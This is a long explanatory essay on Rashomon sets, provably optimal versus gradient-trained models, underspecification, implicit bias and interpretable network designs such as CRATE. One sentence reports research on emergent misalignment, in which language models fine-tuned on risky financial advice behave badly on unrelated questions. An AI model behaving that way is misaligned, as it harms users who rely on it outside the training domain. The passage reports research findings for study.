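One experiment predicted credit card defaults in Taiwan. The table shows the range of the men's predicted default rate minus the women's, in percentage points. The tolerance is how far a system may fall short of the best one, as a share of the distance between the best system and one that makes the same prediction for everybody.

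| Tolerance | Up to 15 coefficients | Up to 9 coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −16.0 to 5.9 | No such system |
| 5% | −18.5 to 7.7 | −9.8 to −1.7 |
| 10% | −21.5 to 12.0 | −12.4 to −0.9 |
| 20% | −23.6 to 13.7 | −17.6 to 5.3 |

With nine coefficients and a tolerance of 5% or 10%, both ends of the range are negative when averaged over five random samples of 500 people. Langlade and colleagues conclude that a scoring system this short and accurate inevitably predicts default more often for women. Each proof is valid for its own 500 people, but the results do not support such a general conclusion. The upper end varies between samples with a standard deviation of about 11 points, and its average is so close to zero that it must have been positive in at least one sample.

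Integer programs can also bound predictive multiplicity. For each person, a solver can look for the most accurate linear model that reverses the prediction for that person. If that model's accuracy is within the tolerance, the prediction is ambiguous. A solver that stops early still gives a range for the share of ambiguous predictions.

For rule sets, *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (2024) concludes that a representative sample may be enough to study fairness. Sampling takes less computation, but it can miss the extremes, which matter most to someone looking for the least discriminatory model.

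### The case for simple accurate models

Breiman believed that accurate models generally have to be complex. Cynthia Rudin, Lesia Semenova and their colleagues argue that his own Rashomon effect suggests otherwise, because a large set of good models probably includes some simple ones.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) explains why a large Rashomon set can contain simple models. The argument starts with a large class of complex models, such as deep trees, and a smaller class of simple ones, such as shallow trees. It assumes that every complex model has a simple model close to it, which makes nearly the same predictions. If the Rashomon set contains a complex model and everything close to it, then it also contains a simple model. If it contains ten such neighbourhoods that do not overlap, it contains at least ten simple models.

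The argument depends mainly on the assumption that some shallow tree makes nearly the same predictions as the best deep tree. Suppose the best deep tree is wrong for 25% of people, and some shallow tree disagrees with it on 3% of them. The shallow tree is then wrong for at most 28%, so it belongs to the Rashomon set if the tolerance is at least three percentage points. The assumption fails on the eight records, because every tree with two or three leaves makes at least two errors and so disagrees with the perfect tree on at least a quarter of the records. The split on c alone enters the Rashomon set only when ε reaches 0.75.

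*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) gives one explanation of why noise in the outcomes makes simple models more competitive. Noise makes a model's training loss a less reliable guide to its performance on new cases. Developers notice the overfitting and restrict themselves to simpler models, and a larger fraction of those perform nearly as well as the best among them.

The eight records illustrate a more direct effect of noise. If chance reverses 40% of the outcomes in a large data set with the same pattern, the true rule is wrong 40% of the time. The split on c agrees with the true rule in three-quarters of cases, so its error rate is 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 60% = 45%. Noise has cut the split's disadvantage from 25 percentage points to 5. The split describes how y comes about no better than before, but the correct description has become much less useful for prediction.

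On real data, different models are often about equally accurate. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues compared seven methods on the FICO loan data, including logistic regression, boosted trees and an eight-layer neural network. Their average test accuracies were between 69.7% and 73.8%, with a spread of about two points around most of them. An interpretable model that adds up separate risk scores had the highest average. A seven-leaf tree, which GOSDT computed in 8.1 seconds, was right about 72% of the time, as was the neural network. Semenova and colleagues examined 52 public data sets. In every one, the best model's training error fell at first as larger models were allowed, then levelled off.

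In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin suggests that Breiman saw a conflict between simplicity and accuracy because his simple models were linear models and CART trees rather than optimised trees. She also reports that when her team predicted manhole fires in New York from very noisy records, complex methods did no better than logistic regression. But power engineers could read the regression models, and their comments helped the team correct the data.

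Most of this evidence comes from one group of collaborators, but a comparison by van der Linden and colleagues supports the same conclusion. On 109 data sets, very large CART trees were only slightly more accurate than small optimal ones.

Models that are equally accurate on today's data are not necessarily interchangeable. In *Revisiting Rashomon*, D'Amour (2021) stresses that they can process the data in substantially different ways. On the FICO data, scrambling an external risk estimate raised the boosted trees' loss by 18%, but the additive model's by only 1%. If the agency that supplies the estimate changed its formula, the boosted trees' performance would probably worsen much more than the additive model's.

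### Where the argument stops

Rudin limits her claim to problems with noisy outcomes. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so outcomes in image recognition have little noise, and she says the same of language. Very complex neural networks dominate both fields. The closeness assumption is also implausible there, since no short list of questions about individual pixels comes close to the predictions of a good image classifier.

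Noise depends partly on which features the data include. If the eight records lacked both b and c, the outcome would look like a coin flip for every value of a, and a one-leaf tree would be as good as any. With b added, a four-leaf tree predicts perfectly. So when a simple model does as well as every complex one, the reason may be only that the data lack an important feature.

The claim also depends on the tolerance, because a large enough tolerance always admits a simple model. On Langlade and colleagues' COMPAS samples, scoring systems within the 1% tolerance had at least 14 nonzero coefficients, while some within the 20% tolerance had as few as five. Some of the extra coefficients may only reflect overfitting to 500 training records, but someone still has to decide how large a loss is acceptable.

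### Who picks the model

Vidal and Ferry take the Rashomon effect to mean that accuracy alone cannot justify the choice of a model. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues welcome the effect because it gives users a choice of models. The tool TimberTrek, for example, lets a person browse the 1,365 best small trees for the COMPAS data and look for one that fits what they know. A doctor might reject a tree in which a worse symptom lowers the predicted risk.

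A lender could use this choice of models to serve its own interests. In the Taiwanese data, systems within the 1% tolerance ranged from one that predicted a default rate 16 points higher for women to one that predicted a rate 6 points higher for men. The lender could pick either extreme and truthfully report near-optimal accuracy, and outsiders who saw only the chosen system would not know about the others. A lender that tries to choose fairly can also go wrong, because the tree that is fairest of ten million on the training records may rank first by luck.

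Bounds on the whole set give outsiders a way to challenge the choice of model. Langlade and colleagues connect them to "business necessity", a defence that companies use when their decisions produce unequal outcomes. The defence requires evidence that no alternative would meet the company's goals with less discriminatory effect, and a solver can test that claim for a given kind of model. But the result depends on the limits chosen. At a tolerance of 5%, the average range for the Taiwanese data includes equal treatment with 15 coefficients but excludes it with nine. A company could therefore strengthen its defence by insisting on a shorter model, and a court would need to ask why the company chose that limit.

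## What gradient training loses, and what it does not

Gradient training also minimises a written formula. For yes/no outcomes this is usually the average logistic loss over the training records, often with a penalty on the size of the weights. It fits on one line whether the model has five parameters or five billion, so a readable objective is no reason to prefer exact methods. Gradient training could still make a system less transparent in four ways:

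- It may stop without any bound on how far the model is from the best one.
- It minimises a surrogate loss, even when people care about the number of errors.
- The result may depend on settings that developers rarely report, such as the initial weights, the size of each step and the order of the records.
- The finished model may have parameters that mean nothing to a reader.

Deep neural networks usually have all four drawbacks, but simpler models show that some of them have causes other than gradient training.

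### A regression that comes with a proof

The lasso version of logistic regression minimises

average logistic loss + p × (sum of the absolute weights)

where p sets the strength of the penalty. This objective is convex, which means that it is shaped like a bowl and has no separate valleys to get stuck in. A tangent to a convex curve never rises above the curve, and that is enough to prove how good the current weights are. With a single weight, the argument goes as follows.

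1. Let w be the current weight and s the slope of the average loss there. For any other weight v, the loss is at least (loss at w) + s × (v − w).
2. Adding the penalty, the objective at v is at least (loss at w) − s × w + (s × v + p × |v|).
3. If s lies between −p and p, the last bracket is never negative, so (loss at w) − s × w is a lower bound for every v.
4. The optimality gap is therefore at most p × |w| + s × w.

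With more features, the gap is at most the sum of these terms. Gradient training already computes the slopes, so the proof takes almost no extra computation.

Suppose the model for the eight records uses only feature c, scoring w when c = 1 and −w when c = 0, and that p is 0.05. At w = 0.90 the slope is about −0.039, so the gap is at most 0.01. At w = 0.85 the gap is at most 0.0005, so few people would train any further.

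The starting weights hardly matter either, because every successful run approaches the same weights unless several sets tie for the minimum. With few nonzero weights, the model is as readable as any other sparse regression. The remaining limitation is that training minimises a surrogate. The proof of optimality covers the logistic loss and the total size of the weights, so it does not show that the model makes the fewest errors of any five-feature model. Exact methods can minimise errors directly, although RiskSLIM also minimises the logistic loss.

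### Readable trees without a proof

A small change to a threshold in a decision tree usually changes no predictions, so gradient training has no slope to follow. *GradTree* (Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2023) gets round this by using one version of the tree to make predictions and a smoother version to work out how to adjust it. Each split has a weight and a threshold for every feature. To make a prediction, the tree rounds each choice to all or nothing, using only the feature with the largest weight and sending each record entirely left or right. The method computes the adjustments without this rounding, as if a record could go 60% to the right and 40% to the left. Records close to a threshold then influence it most. After training, the method deletes empty branches, which leaves an ordinary tree with one feature per split.

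The method adjusts all the splits together, so in principle a first split on a can become useful as the splits below it move towards b. CART misses this combination. But the adjustments are calculated from a function that approximates the tree. *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (2026) argues that such approximations hamper training, and offers a method without them. Its trees are oblique, meaning each split tests a mixture of features, so they are harder to read.

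Marton and colleagues run the training from several random starting points and keep the tree that does best on validation records. They do not look for a provable optimum. The table shows average macro F1 scores on 22 data sets with yes/no outcomes. Macro F1 gives both outcomes equal weight and has a maximum of 1.

| Method | Training score | Test score | Average tree size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CART | 0.938 | 0.755 | 67 |
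| DL8.5 (exact) | 0.925 | 0.723 | 28 |
| GradTree | 0.823 | 0.771 | 54 |

GradTree fitted the training records worst and predicted new ones best, but this is weak evidence against exact trees. DL8.5 could not go deeper than four levels, and it needed numeric features divided into five ranges. Its scores were identical with default and tuned settings, so the researchers apparently did not tune the size of its trees. Van der Linden and colleagues found that optimal trees can overfit unless their size is tuned.

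Some of the training scores also look too high to reflect overfitting alone. On census data about income, DL8.5 scored 0.967 in training and 0.723 in testing, but a tree with at most 16 leaves cannot memorise the records of tens of thousands of people. Part of the gap probably comes from the artificial training records that the researchers added wherever one outcome was rare.

GradTree took 35 seconds on average, and CART took less than one. DL8.5 usually finished within ten seconds, but on one data set it found no tree in an hour. CART had the best results overall for data with more than two possible outcomes. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, gives another reason to train trees with gradient descent. They can then form part of larger systems that already rely on gradients, such as a model that combines a table of patient data with images.

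### Networks with and without a proof

Squared error is never negative, so zero is a lower bound for every model. A network that fits all its training outcomes exactly reaches this bound, so we can prove it is optimal without a solver.

For the eight records, a network with one layer of 20 intermediate units has 101 parameters, easily enough to fit them perfectly. But a doctor reading weights such as 0.37 and −1.12 would not learn that patients recover when they take exactly one of the two drugs, which is easy to see in the four-leaf tree. Like the tied trees, networks that fit the eight records perfectly can also make different predictions for new patients.

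Proving that a trained network is optimal takes more work when the lowest possible loss is above zero, although researchers can recast the training of some small networks as a convex problem. For large networks there is usually no useful lower bound on the loss. A language model predicts the next word of a text, and its loss cannot approach zero because several words are often plausible. If training ends with a loss of 2.0, nobody can say whether the best network of that size would reach 1.9 or 1.5.

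| Model trained by gradients | Useful bound on the gap | Depends on unstated settings | Readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse logistic regression | Yes | Hardly | Yes |
| Decision tree | No | Yes | Yes |
| Small network with a perfect fit | Yes | Yes, because many networks fit perfectly | No |
| Ordinary deep network | Usually not | Yes | No |

Gradient training can produce a readable regression or an unreadable network, so readability depends on the model's class. Whether a bound is available depends mostly on the shape of the objective. The need for a surrogate loss is the drawback that comes most directly from gradient training, because gradients require a loss that changes smoothly.

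In return, gradient training works on far larger problems than exact methods can handle. Solvers seldom prove decision trees optimal beyond a depth of five, and the largest regressions proved optimal choose a few dozen features from about 100,000. Researchers now routinely use gradient training to adjust language models with tens of billions of parameters on modest budgets. No exact method can train a useful image classifier or language model, so developers of these systems do not give up a proof of optimality by choosing gradient training.

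### Equal scores, different behaviour

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out records from the same source. These models resemble a Rashomon set, but the concern is that the procedure picks one of them arbitrarily and the usual test cannot distinguish them.

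D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is a standard epidemic model, with one parameter for how fast the disease spreads (β) and another for how many days people stay infectious (D). Early on, cases grow at a rate of about β − 1/D per day, and the data from this period determine only that rate. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives a rate of 0.2, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and less than 5% in the second. When they fitted the model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on their starting value of D.

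The epidemic model is readable because it has only two parameters, each with a clear meaning. An exact solver would not help, because two different pairs of parameter values fit the early data equally well, and the solver, like gradient training, would have to return one of them. More data, or outside knowledge of how long patients stay infectious, would show which pair is correct.

Deep networks have far more freedom of this kind. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator. Their accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones.

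In another experiment, they trained 100 language models to judge how similar two sentences are. All had similar accuracy, but they differed in how strongly they associated professions with men or women. The correlation between these associations and employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

Linear models were affected as well. The researchers built 1,000 scores that predicted eye pressure from genes, each with a different choice among closely related genetic variants. The scores performed almost equally well on British test data, but their performance varied much more on people from other backgrounds. Here the variation came from the choice of features, and a proof of optimality on the British records would not have revealed it.

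The problem persists in more recent work. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recognition model six times with 460 hours of recordings. On held-out recordings from the same collection, the six versions' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a more varied collection, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the version that did best on the original collection did worst. For Black speakers in a third collection, the error rate varied by 4.68 points.

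All six versions had the same initial weights. The seed determined only the order of the recordings and which parts of the network were randomly switched off at each training step. Without the random switching, 78% of the variation in the main fairness measure remained. The order of the recordings is therefore the likely cause, although Ginjala and colleagues did not rule out small differences in how the hardware adds numbers. Few developers would think to report the order of their data, or expect it to affect how well a system understands one ethnic group. With 960 hours of more varied speech, the seed mattered much less but still had some effect.

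Some properties of a trained model barely change with the seed or the learning schedule. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) adapted a model with 35 billion parameters three times, and found that scores varied more between seeds than with any change to the data or training recipe that it tested. Yet all three versions reasoned in Greek every time, at about the same length. In *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026), three language models mostly agreed on which sentences were grammatical, with a median difference between seeds of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) examined models that behave badly on unrelated questions after training on risky financial advice. How badly they behaved depended mainly on how closely they fitted the advice, and changing the learning schedule made no meaningful difference.

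The results are compatible if seeds matter most where the training data give little guidance. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that models trained with different seeds agree more on common words than on rare ones. Late in training, the larger models also grew more alike, while the smaller ones did not. Nobody knows how far this trend continues as models get larger, because training the largest models repeatedly is very expensive. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released 50 training runs, but its largest models have only 410 million parameters.

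Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, conclude that standard tests alone cannot show that a widely used general system is safe, because two networks can match on the training data but compute their answers differently. Tests under unusual conditions, which D'Amour and colleagues recommend, help with conditions somebody has thought of.

### Why the exact minimum may not be the best model

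When many models reach the same minimum, the training method determines which one training produces. Researchers call the method's preference for some models implicit bias, because that preference is not part of the objective.

Suppose a linear regression has one training record, with features 2 and 1 and outcome 5. Any weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 5 fit it exactly.

| How the weights arise | w₁ | w₂ | Sum of squares |
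|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from 0 and 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Gradient descent from 1 and 1 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 5.2 |
| Changing only the weight with the steepest slope, from 0 and 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 6.25 |
| Another exact fit, which a solver could return | −10 | 25 | 725 |

Each gradient step changes the weights in proportion to the features, two units of w₁ for every unit of w₂. If the weights start at zero, these steps lead to the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. According to *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026), the same holds for linear regression in general. For logistic regression on records that a straight boundary can separate, gradient descent instead approaches the boundary with the widest margin. Methods that change one weight at a time tend towards sparser models, as *Understanding the Implicit Regularization of Gradient Descent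 in Over-parameterized Models* (2025) explains.

Smaller weights can predict better on noisy data, as with the lasso. They also make predictions less sensitive to errors in the features. An error of 0.1 in the second feature changes the prediction by 0.1 with weights of 2 and 1, but by 2.5 with weights of −10 and 25. All four rows of the table have a training error of zero, so a proof of optimality would not distinguish between them.

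Developers sometimes avoid the minimum on purpose. Marton and colleagues stop training when the results on validation records no longer improve, even if the training loss could still fall. None of this counts against exact optimisation as such, because developers can write the preference into the problem:

minimise w₁² + w₂², subject to 2w₁ + w₂ = 5

A solver then returns 2 and 1, and a reader can see why. However, *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression* (Varma and Hassibi, 2025) shows that the best preference depends on the noise, on how the features vary together and on the likely values of the true weights.

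Researchers have worked out the missing term for some simple networks, often only approximately, but nobody can yet write it down for deep networks. The one-line objective of a deep network is therefore less informative than it appears, because it does not determine which of the many low-loss networks training will produce.

It is also unclear how much gradient training contributes to a network's ability to predict new cases. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes the volume hypothesis, which holds that networks that predict well take up more of the space of possible weights than networks that predict badly, so almost any search is likely to find one that predicts well. In experiments that support the hypothesis, researchers drew weights at random until a network fitted the training data. On very simple tasks, the resulting networks predicted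 new cases about as well as networks trained by gradient descent.

Other experiments with random weights gave poor predictions. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggest that the amount of data explains why the results conflict. In networks with binary weights, they found that the advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrank as the training data grew. If that holds for ordinary networks, good predictions come more from the network's design and the data than from the gradient method. Neither explanation would give a reason to expect good predictions from a solver that returned an arbitrary optimal network.

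### Can a learning system be a glass box?

Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, disagree about whether a highly capable system could be understandable by design. Some hope for a short, elegant program whose every part has a known purpose. Wyeth, in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, which he describes as intuitive speculation, agrees that a fairly short program for intelligence is probably possible. But he expects it to learn and modify itself until it looks like noise, and he doubts that its elegant beginnings would then make it any safer.

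He points out that the procedure for training a language model is fairly simple, while the trained model is extremely complicated. He also cites Shane Legg's theorem that a program able to learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must itself be about that complex. There may also be no proof that the program is the best possible, because for some problems every algorithm has a faster alternative. An unlimited set of programs need not include a best one, unlike the 244 trees for the eight records.

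A commenter illustrates the point with the fact that tires are usually black. If programmers write such facts into the source code, it becomes huge and unreadable, because the world is complicated. If they don't, the program has to learn them, and its short learning rule is no more reassuring than the one behind GPT-3, an early large language model. Another commenter replies that a well-understood design can still rule out particular failures. For example, a system that cannot assign extreme probabilities would not hand over its money for a tiny chance of an astronomical reward. Wyeth also expects a deeper understanding of intelligence to help, mainly by letting people choose more wisely what the system optimises.

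The four cases support parts of both positions. A sparse logistic regression is a glass box throughout, with a short learning rule, a proof and a readable result. This works because the task needs only a few features, and the commenter's argument is weak in that case.

People can read a gradient-trained tree even though its training combines approximate gradients, random restarts and early stopping. For a patient or an auditor, a readable tree is more useful than an unreadable model produced by a more elegant learning program.

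The rule behind the eight records can be stated in one sentence, but the small network that fits them encodes it in 101 numbers that are hard to interpret. A model can therefore be unreadable even when the world it describes is simple. Choosing a better model class could make some systems much easier to understand without any loss of accuracy.

Wyeth's argument is strongest for ordinary deep networks. A model that answers questions about medicine, law and car tires has to store an enormous number of facts, however it learns them. But Legg's theorem only concerns how much a program must contain, so it does not rule out a capable system organised so that people can look things up in it, as they do in an encyclopaedia. Nobody has yet built such a system that rivals a large language model, whether with gradients or with a solver.

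## Neural networks tied to a stated optimisation problem

Researchers have tried to bring explicit optimisation to neural networks in two ways. One is to train a small network to a proved optimum, as exact methods do for trees. The other is to build a network from layers that each carry out a step of a known algorithm, so a reader can tell what every layer is for.

### A convex problem with the same minimum

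Most modern networks contain rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, and zero otherwise. A two-layer network outputs a weighted sum of the outputs of many ReLUs. Its training loss is not convex, so gradient training can get stuck before reaching the lowest loss.

Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, constructed a convex problem and proved that it has the same minimum as the network's training problem, provided the network has enough units.

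1. List the activation patterns. A pattern records which training records switch a unit on. Many different weights produce the same pattern, so the list is finite.
2. Treat each pattern as a linear model. Once we know which records switch a unit on, its output is an ordinary weighted sum for those records and zero for the rest.
3. Give every pattern two sets of weights, one whose output adds to the prediction and one whose output subtracts from it.
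4. Constrain each set to match its pattern. The weighted sum must be at least zero for records that switch the unit on, and at most zero for the others.
5. Minimise ½ × (sum of squared errors) + β × (sum of the lengths of the weight sets), where the length is the square root of the sum of squares.

The penalty in the last step has the same effect as the usual penalty on squared weights in a network. It makes most of the weight sets exactly zero, and each remaining set becomes a unit.

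With only features a and b, the eight records reduce to four pairs. Four pairs have 16 conceivable on/off patterns, but a single unit can produce only 14 of them, because no straight line separates the pairs where a and b differ from those where they agree. Each set has three weights, for a, b and a constant, so the convex problem has 14 × 2 × 3 = 84 variables. It also has 112 inequalities. As β approaches zero, all but two of the 28 weight sets vanish, and the best network computes

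prediction = max(a − b, 0) + max(b − a, 0)

One unit responds to a without b, and the other to b without a. A doctor could read this network, but not a larger one that fits the same records with 101 weights.

### How far the convex approach reaches

The number of patterns grows quickly with the number of features. For 1,000 records, Pilanci and Ergen's formula allows up to 999,002 patterns with three independent columns of data and about 5 × 10²¹ with ten. For a fixed number of columns, the convex version's computing time is polynomial in the number of records. It also avoids the exponential growth with the number of units that the best earlier exact method had. Its time still grows exponentially with the number of features, and Pilanci and Ergen cite a proof that no method can avoid this unless P = NP, even for a network with two units.

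Their experiments were accordingly small. On five records with one feature, gradient training often got stuck when the network had few units, and reached the optimum more often with more units. In their main experiments, the largest data set they solved with every pattern had 50 records and two features. For 106 small images with 100 features each, they used only some of the patterns.

Sampling patterns this way is now the usual approach, but it weakens the proof. *Optimal Sets and Solution Paths of ReLU Networks* (2023) cites a result that the minimum of any sampled problem is a stationary point of the original, so gradient training could also have stopped there, and a better network might still exist. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) relies on a theorem that sampling leaves the optimum unchanged under mild conditions. The paper applies the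 method to preference learning, in which a model learns from people's choices between answers. *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (2025) instead assumes that most weights are zero, which greatly reduces the number of patterns and can make sampling unnecessary.

Other researchers have extended the theory. *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time* (2024) lists exact convex versions of convolutional networks, deeper networks and transformers, but adds that exact training algorithms are often intractable in practice even for two layers. *Convex Formulations for Training Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) gives a different exact formulation, a copositive program. Such programs are convex but generally hard to solve, so convexity alone does not make a proof of optimality practical to compute.

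Pilanci and Ergen describe the trained network as a sparse mixture of linear models. This makes its structure clearer, but how readable it is still depends on the number of units and features. Each linear model in the network for a and b has two weights, both of which refer to a drug. In a network for Pilanci and Ergen's small images, each would have 100 weights, and a proof that those weights are optimal would not explain them.

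### Networks with on/off weights

Integer programming suits networks whose weights can take only a few values. In a binarised network every weight is −1 or 1, so a solver needs one 0-or-1 variable per weight, plus others to track each unit's output on each training record. In 2019 Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues used integer and constraint programming to train binarised networks to recognise handwritten digits. When trained on dozens of images rather than the usual 60,000, these networks did better on new images than gradient-trained ones. The networks are still hard to read, because a unit that adds some pixels and subtracts hundreds of others has no obvious meaning.

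*Optimizing Sparse Boolean Rule Networks using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (Pammer, Fürnkranz and Sinnl, 2026) describes a neural network that represents a rule set, so every weight has a meaning. Each hidden unit is a rule, and each weight is 1 if a condition belongs to that rule and 0 if it does not.

The solver minimises

errors + α × √(records ÷ inputs) × (number of weights equal to 1)

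and the researchers set α to 0.06 after tuning. The eight records have six inputs, namely a, b, c and their opposites, so each condition costs about 0.07 errors. With two hidden units, one optimal network consists of the rules "a without b" and "b without a". It makes no errors and its four conditions cost 0.28.

Users must choose the number of hidden units in advance. A unit with no conditions would apply to everybody, so the solver cannot leave a spare unit empty. It copies the shortest rule into the spare unit, and users delete the duplicate afterwards.

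Much of Pammer and colleagues' work went into reducing the number of variables. A straightforward encoding has a 0-or-1 variable for each rule's result on each record. They avoid these variables for records whose outcome is 0. Such a record counts as an error unless every rule contains at least one condition that the record fails, which the solver can check from the weights alone. With about 1,000 artificial records and 20 hidden units, their changes reduce the number of 0-or-1 variables from more than 20,000 to a few hundred.

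On nine standard data sets with up to 8,124 records, the networks averaged 98.97% accuracy on held-out records, compared with 97.31% for CART. The searches had time limits ranging from 30 seconds to two hours, and the researchers do not report optimality gaps.

Another test used a data set on income with more than 48,000 records and 130 yes/no features. The solver's accuracy was 76.07% after 15 minutes, the same as predicting a low income for everybody, and 80.28% after two hours. When the solver started from the rules of RIPPER, a greedy method, it reached 84.75% in five minutes. Also deleting 70% of the connections that RIPPER had not used gave the best result, 85.52%. RIPPER alone was only about one percentage point worse than this, so at this size most of the accuracy came from the greedy method.

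| Method | Largest problem in the experiments | What the search established |
|---|---|---|
| Convex problem, all patterns | 50 records, 2 features | The optimum |
| Convex problem, some patterns | 106 images, 100 features | At best, the optimum for those patterns |
| Boolean rule network | 8,124 records, or over 48,000 with help from a greedy method | A good network, with no reported gap |

### Layers that imitate an algorithm

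The second approach leaves training to gradients and makes the purpose of each layer explicit. It grew out of sparse coding, which describes a signal as a mixture of a few patterns from a dictionary. The mixture is called the code, and the best one minimises

½ × (squared error of the reconstructed signal) + λ × (sum of the absolute values in the code)

This is the same problem as the lasso, with different names. Iterative soft-thresholding solves it by alternately adjusting the code to reduce the reconstruction error and moving each number in the code towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping if it reaches zero.

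Suppose the signal is 3, the dictionary has a single pattern of size 1, and λ is 1. The best code is 2, with an objective of 2.5. Starting from a code of 0 with a step size of 0.5, the algorithm produces the codes 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and the objective falls from 4.5 to 3, then 2.63, then 2.53.

Each step of the algorithm multiplies numbers by fixed weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function, as a network layer does. In 2010 Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun turned a few of these steps into a network, known as LISTA, and used training to set the multipliers and the amount of shrinkage. Researchers call this unrolling. In the example, training could lead to a step size of 1, which reaches the answer immediately.

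The original algorithm lowers the objective at every step because its multipliers come from the dictionary and its step size is small enough. Learned values may not meet those conditions. With a step size of 3, the code in the example alternates between 6 and 0, and the objective at 6 is 10.5.

### The white-box transformer

*White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (Yu, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) applies unrolling to the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer divides its input into tokens, such as words or small image patches, and represents each as a list of numbers. In every layer, an attention block mixes information between tokens, and another block then processes each token separately.

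Their network, CRATE, follows an objective called sparse rate reduction, which its layers should increase:

R − Rᶜ − λ × (number of nonzero entries)

R estimates the bits needed to store all the tokens to a given precision, and is high when the tokens are spread out. Rᶜ estimates the bits needed when the tokens are projected onto several learned subspaces, each a small set of directions, such as one axis of a graph. It is low when the projected tokens are compact within each subspace. The table shows the three quantities for two tokens with two numbers each and two subspaces with one direction each.

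| Tokens | Subspaces | R | Rᶜ | Nonzero entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | The two axes | 1.00 | 0.58 | 2 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | The two axes | 0.79 | 0.50 | 2 |
| (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) | The axes turned by 45° | 1.00 | 0.58 | 4 |

The first row has the best objective. In the second, the tokens have become identical, so R − Rᶜ falls from 0.42 to 0.29. The third has the same R and Rᶜ as the first, but has more nonzero entries.

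In each CRATE layer, an attention block takes a step meant to lower Rᶜ. The next block takes one step of iterative soft-thresholding, which is meant to reduce the number of nonzero entries while keeping R roughly constant. Yu and colleagues call the result "fully mathematically interpretable". The subspaces and dictionaries, however, are learned by ordinary gradient training, which for image classification minimises a classification loss rather than the objective the layers are designed to optimise.

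CRATE was less accurate for its size than the standard vision transformer, ViT, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CRATE-Base | 22.8 million | 70.8% |
| CRATE-Large | 77.6 million | 71.3% |
| ViT-Tiny | 5.7 million | 71.5% |
| ViT-Small | 22.1 million | 72.4% |

*Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) closed much of this gap with a larger training set and a new version, CRATE-α, whose best model reached 85.1%. The new version made the dictionary four times as large, used a different dictionary to turn the code back into tokens, and added the result to the block's input instead of replacing the input. In one test these changes raised accuracy from 68.5% to 76.5%. Yang and colleagues maintain that the network remains mathematically interpretable, but sparse coding requires the same dictionary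 to produce the code and reconstruct the signal, so the second dictionary weakens the network's link to it.

On text, CRATE-α still performed worse than the older language model GPT-2. With about 120 million parameters each, CRATE-α had a loss of 3.14 and GPT-2 had a loss of 2.85, although CRATE-α had completed only 55% of its planned training.

### Do trained layers lower the objective?

Yu and colleagues measured Rᶜ and the share of nonzero entries after each layer of a trained CRATE network. Both usually fell from one layer to the next, and training made the decreases larger. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a book that presents CRATE, also reports that each layer consistently lowers both.

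Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, found a flaw in the derivation. Rᶜ is a sum of logarithms, and near 1 the logarithm of x is approximately

(x − 1) − ½ × (x − 1)²

The attention block follows the slope of the second term and omits the first. At x = 1.5 the logarithm slopes upwards, so a downhill step should reduce x, but the second term alone slopes downwards there, so the step increases x. In a test with 12 attention blocks and random weights, every block raised Rᶜ, which it was supposed to lower.

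Reversing the sign of the update corrects the direction. Hu and colleagues compared several versions on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images.

| Attention block | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| As derived | 76.87% |
| With the sign reversed, to lower Rᶜ | 81.52% |
| With the output weights rearranged | 85.49% |
| As used in practice, with freely learned output weights | 86.67% |

The most commonly used version is also the most accurate, but its output weights do not follow from the derivation. A version that follows the objective more closely is about five points less accurate.

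Hu and colleagues also tracked the whole objective, including R, through complete networks. Before training, its value improved over roughly the first nine of 12 layers. Training then made the value worse at almost every layer. They suspect that too much compression discards information needed for classification. The result shows that a CRATE network can become better at its task while scoring worse on its stated objective. It does not strictly contradict the measurements by Yu and colleagues, who used other images and did not include R.

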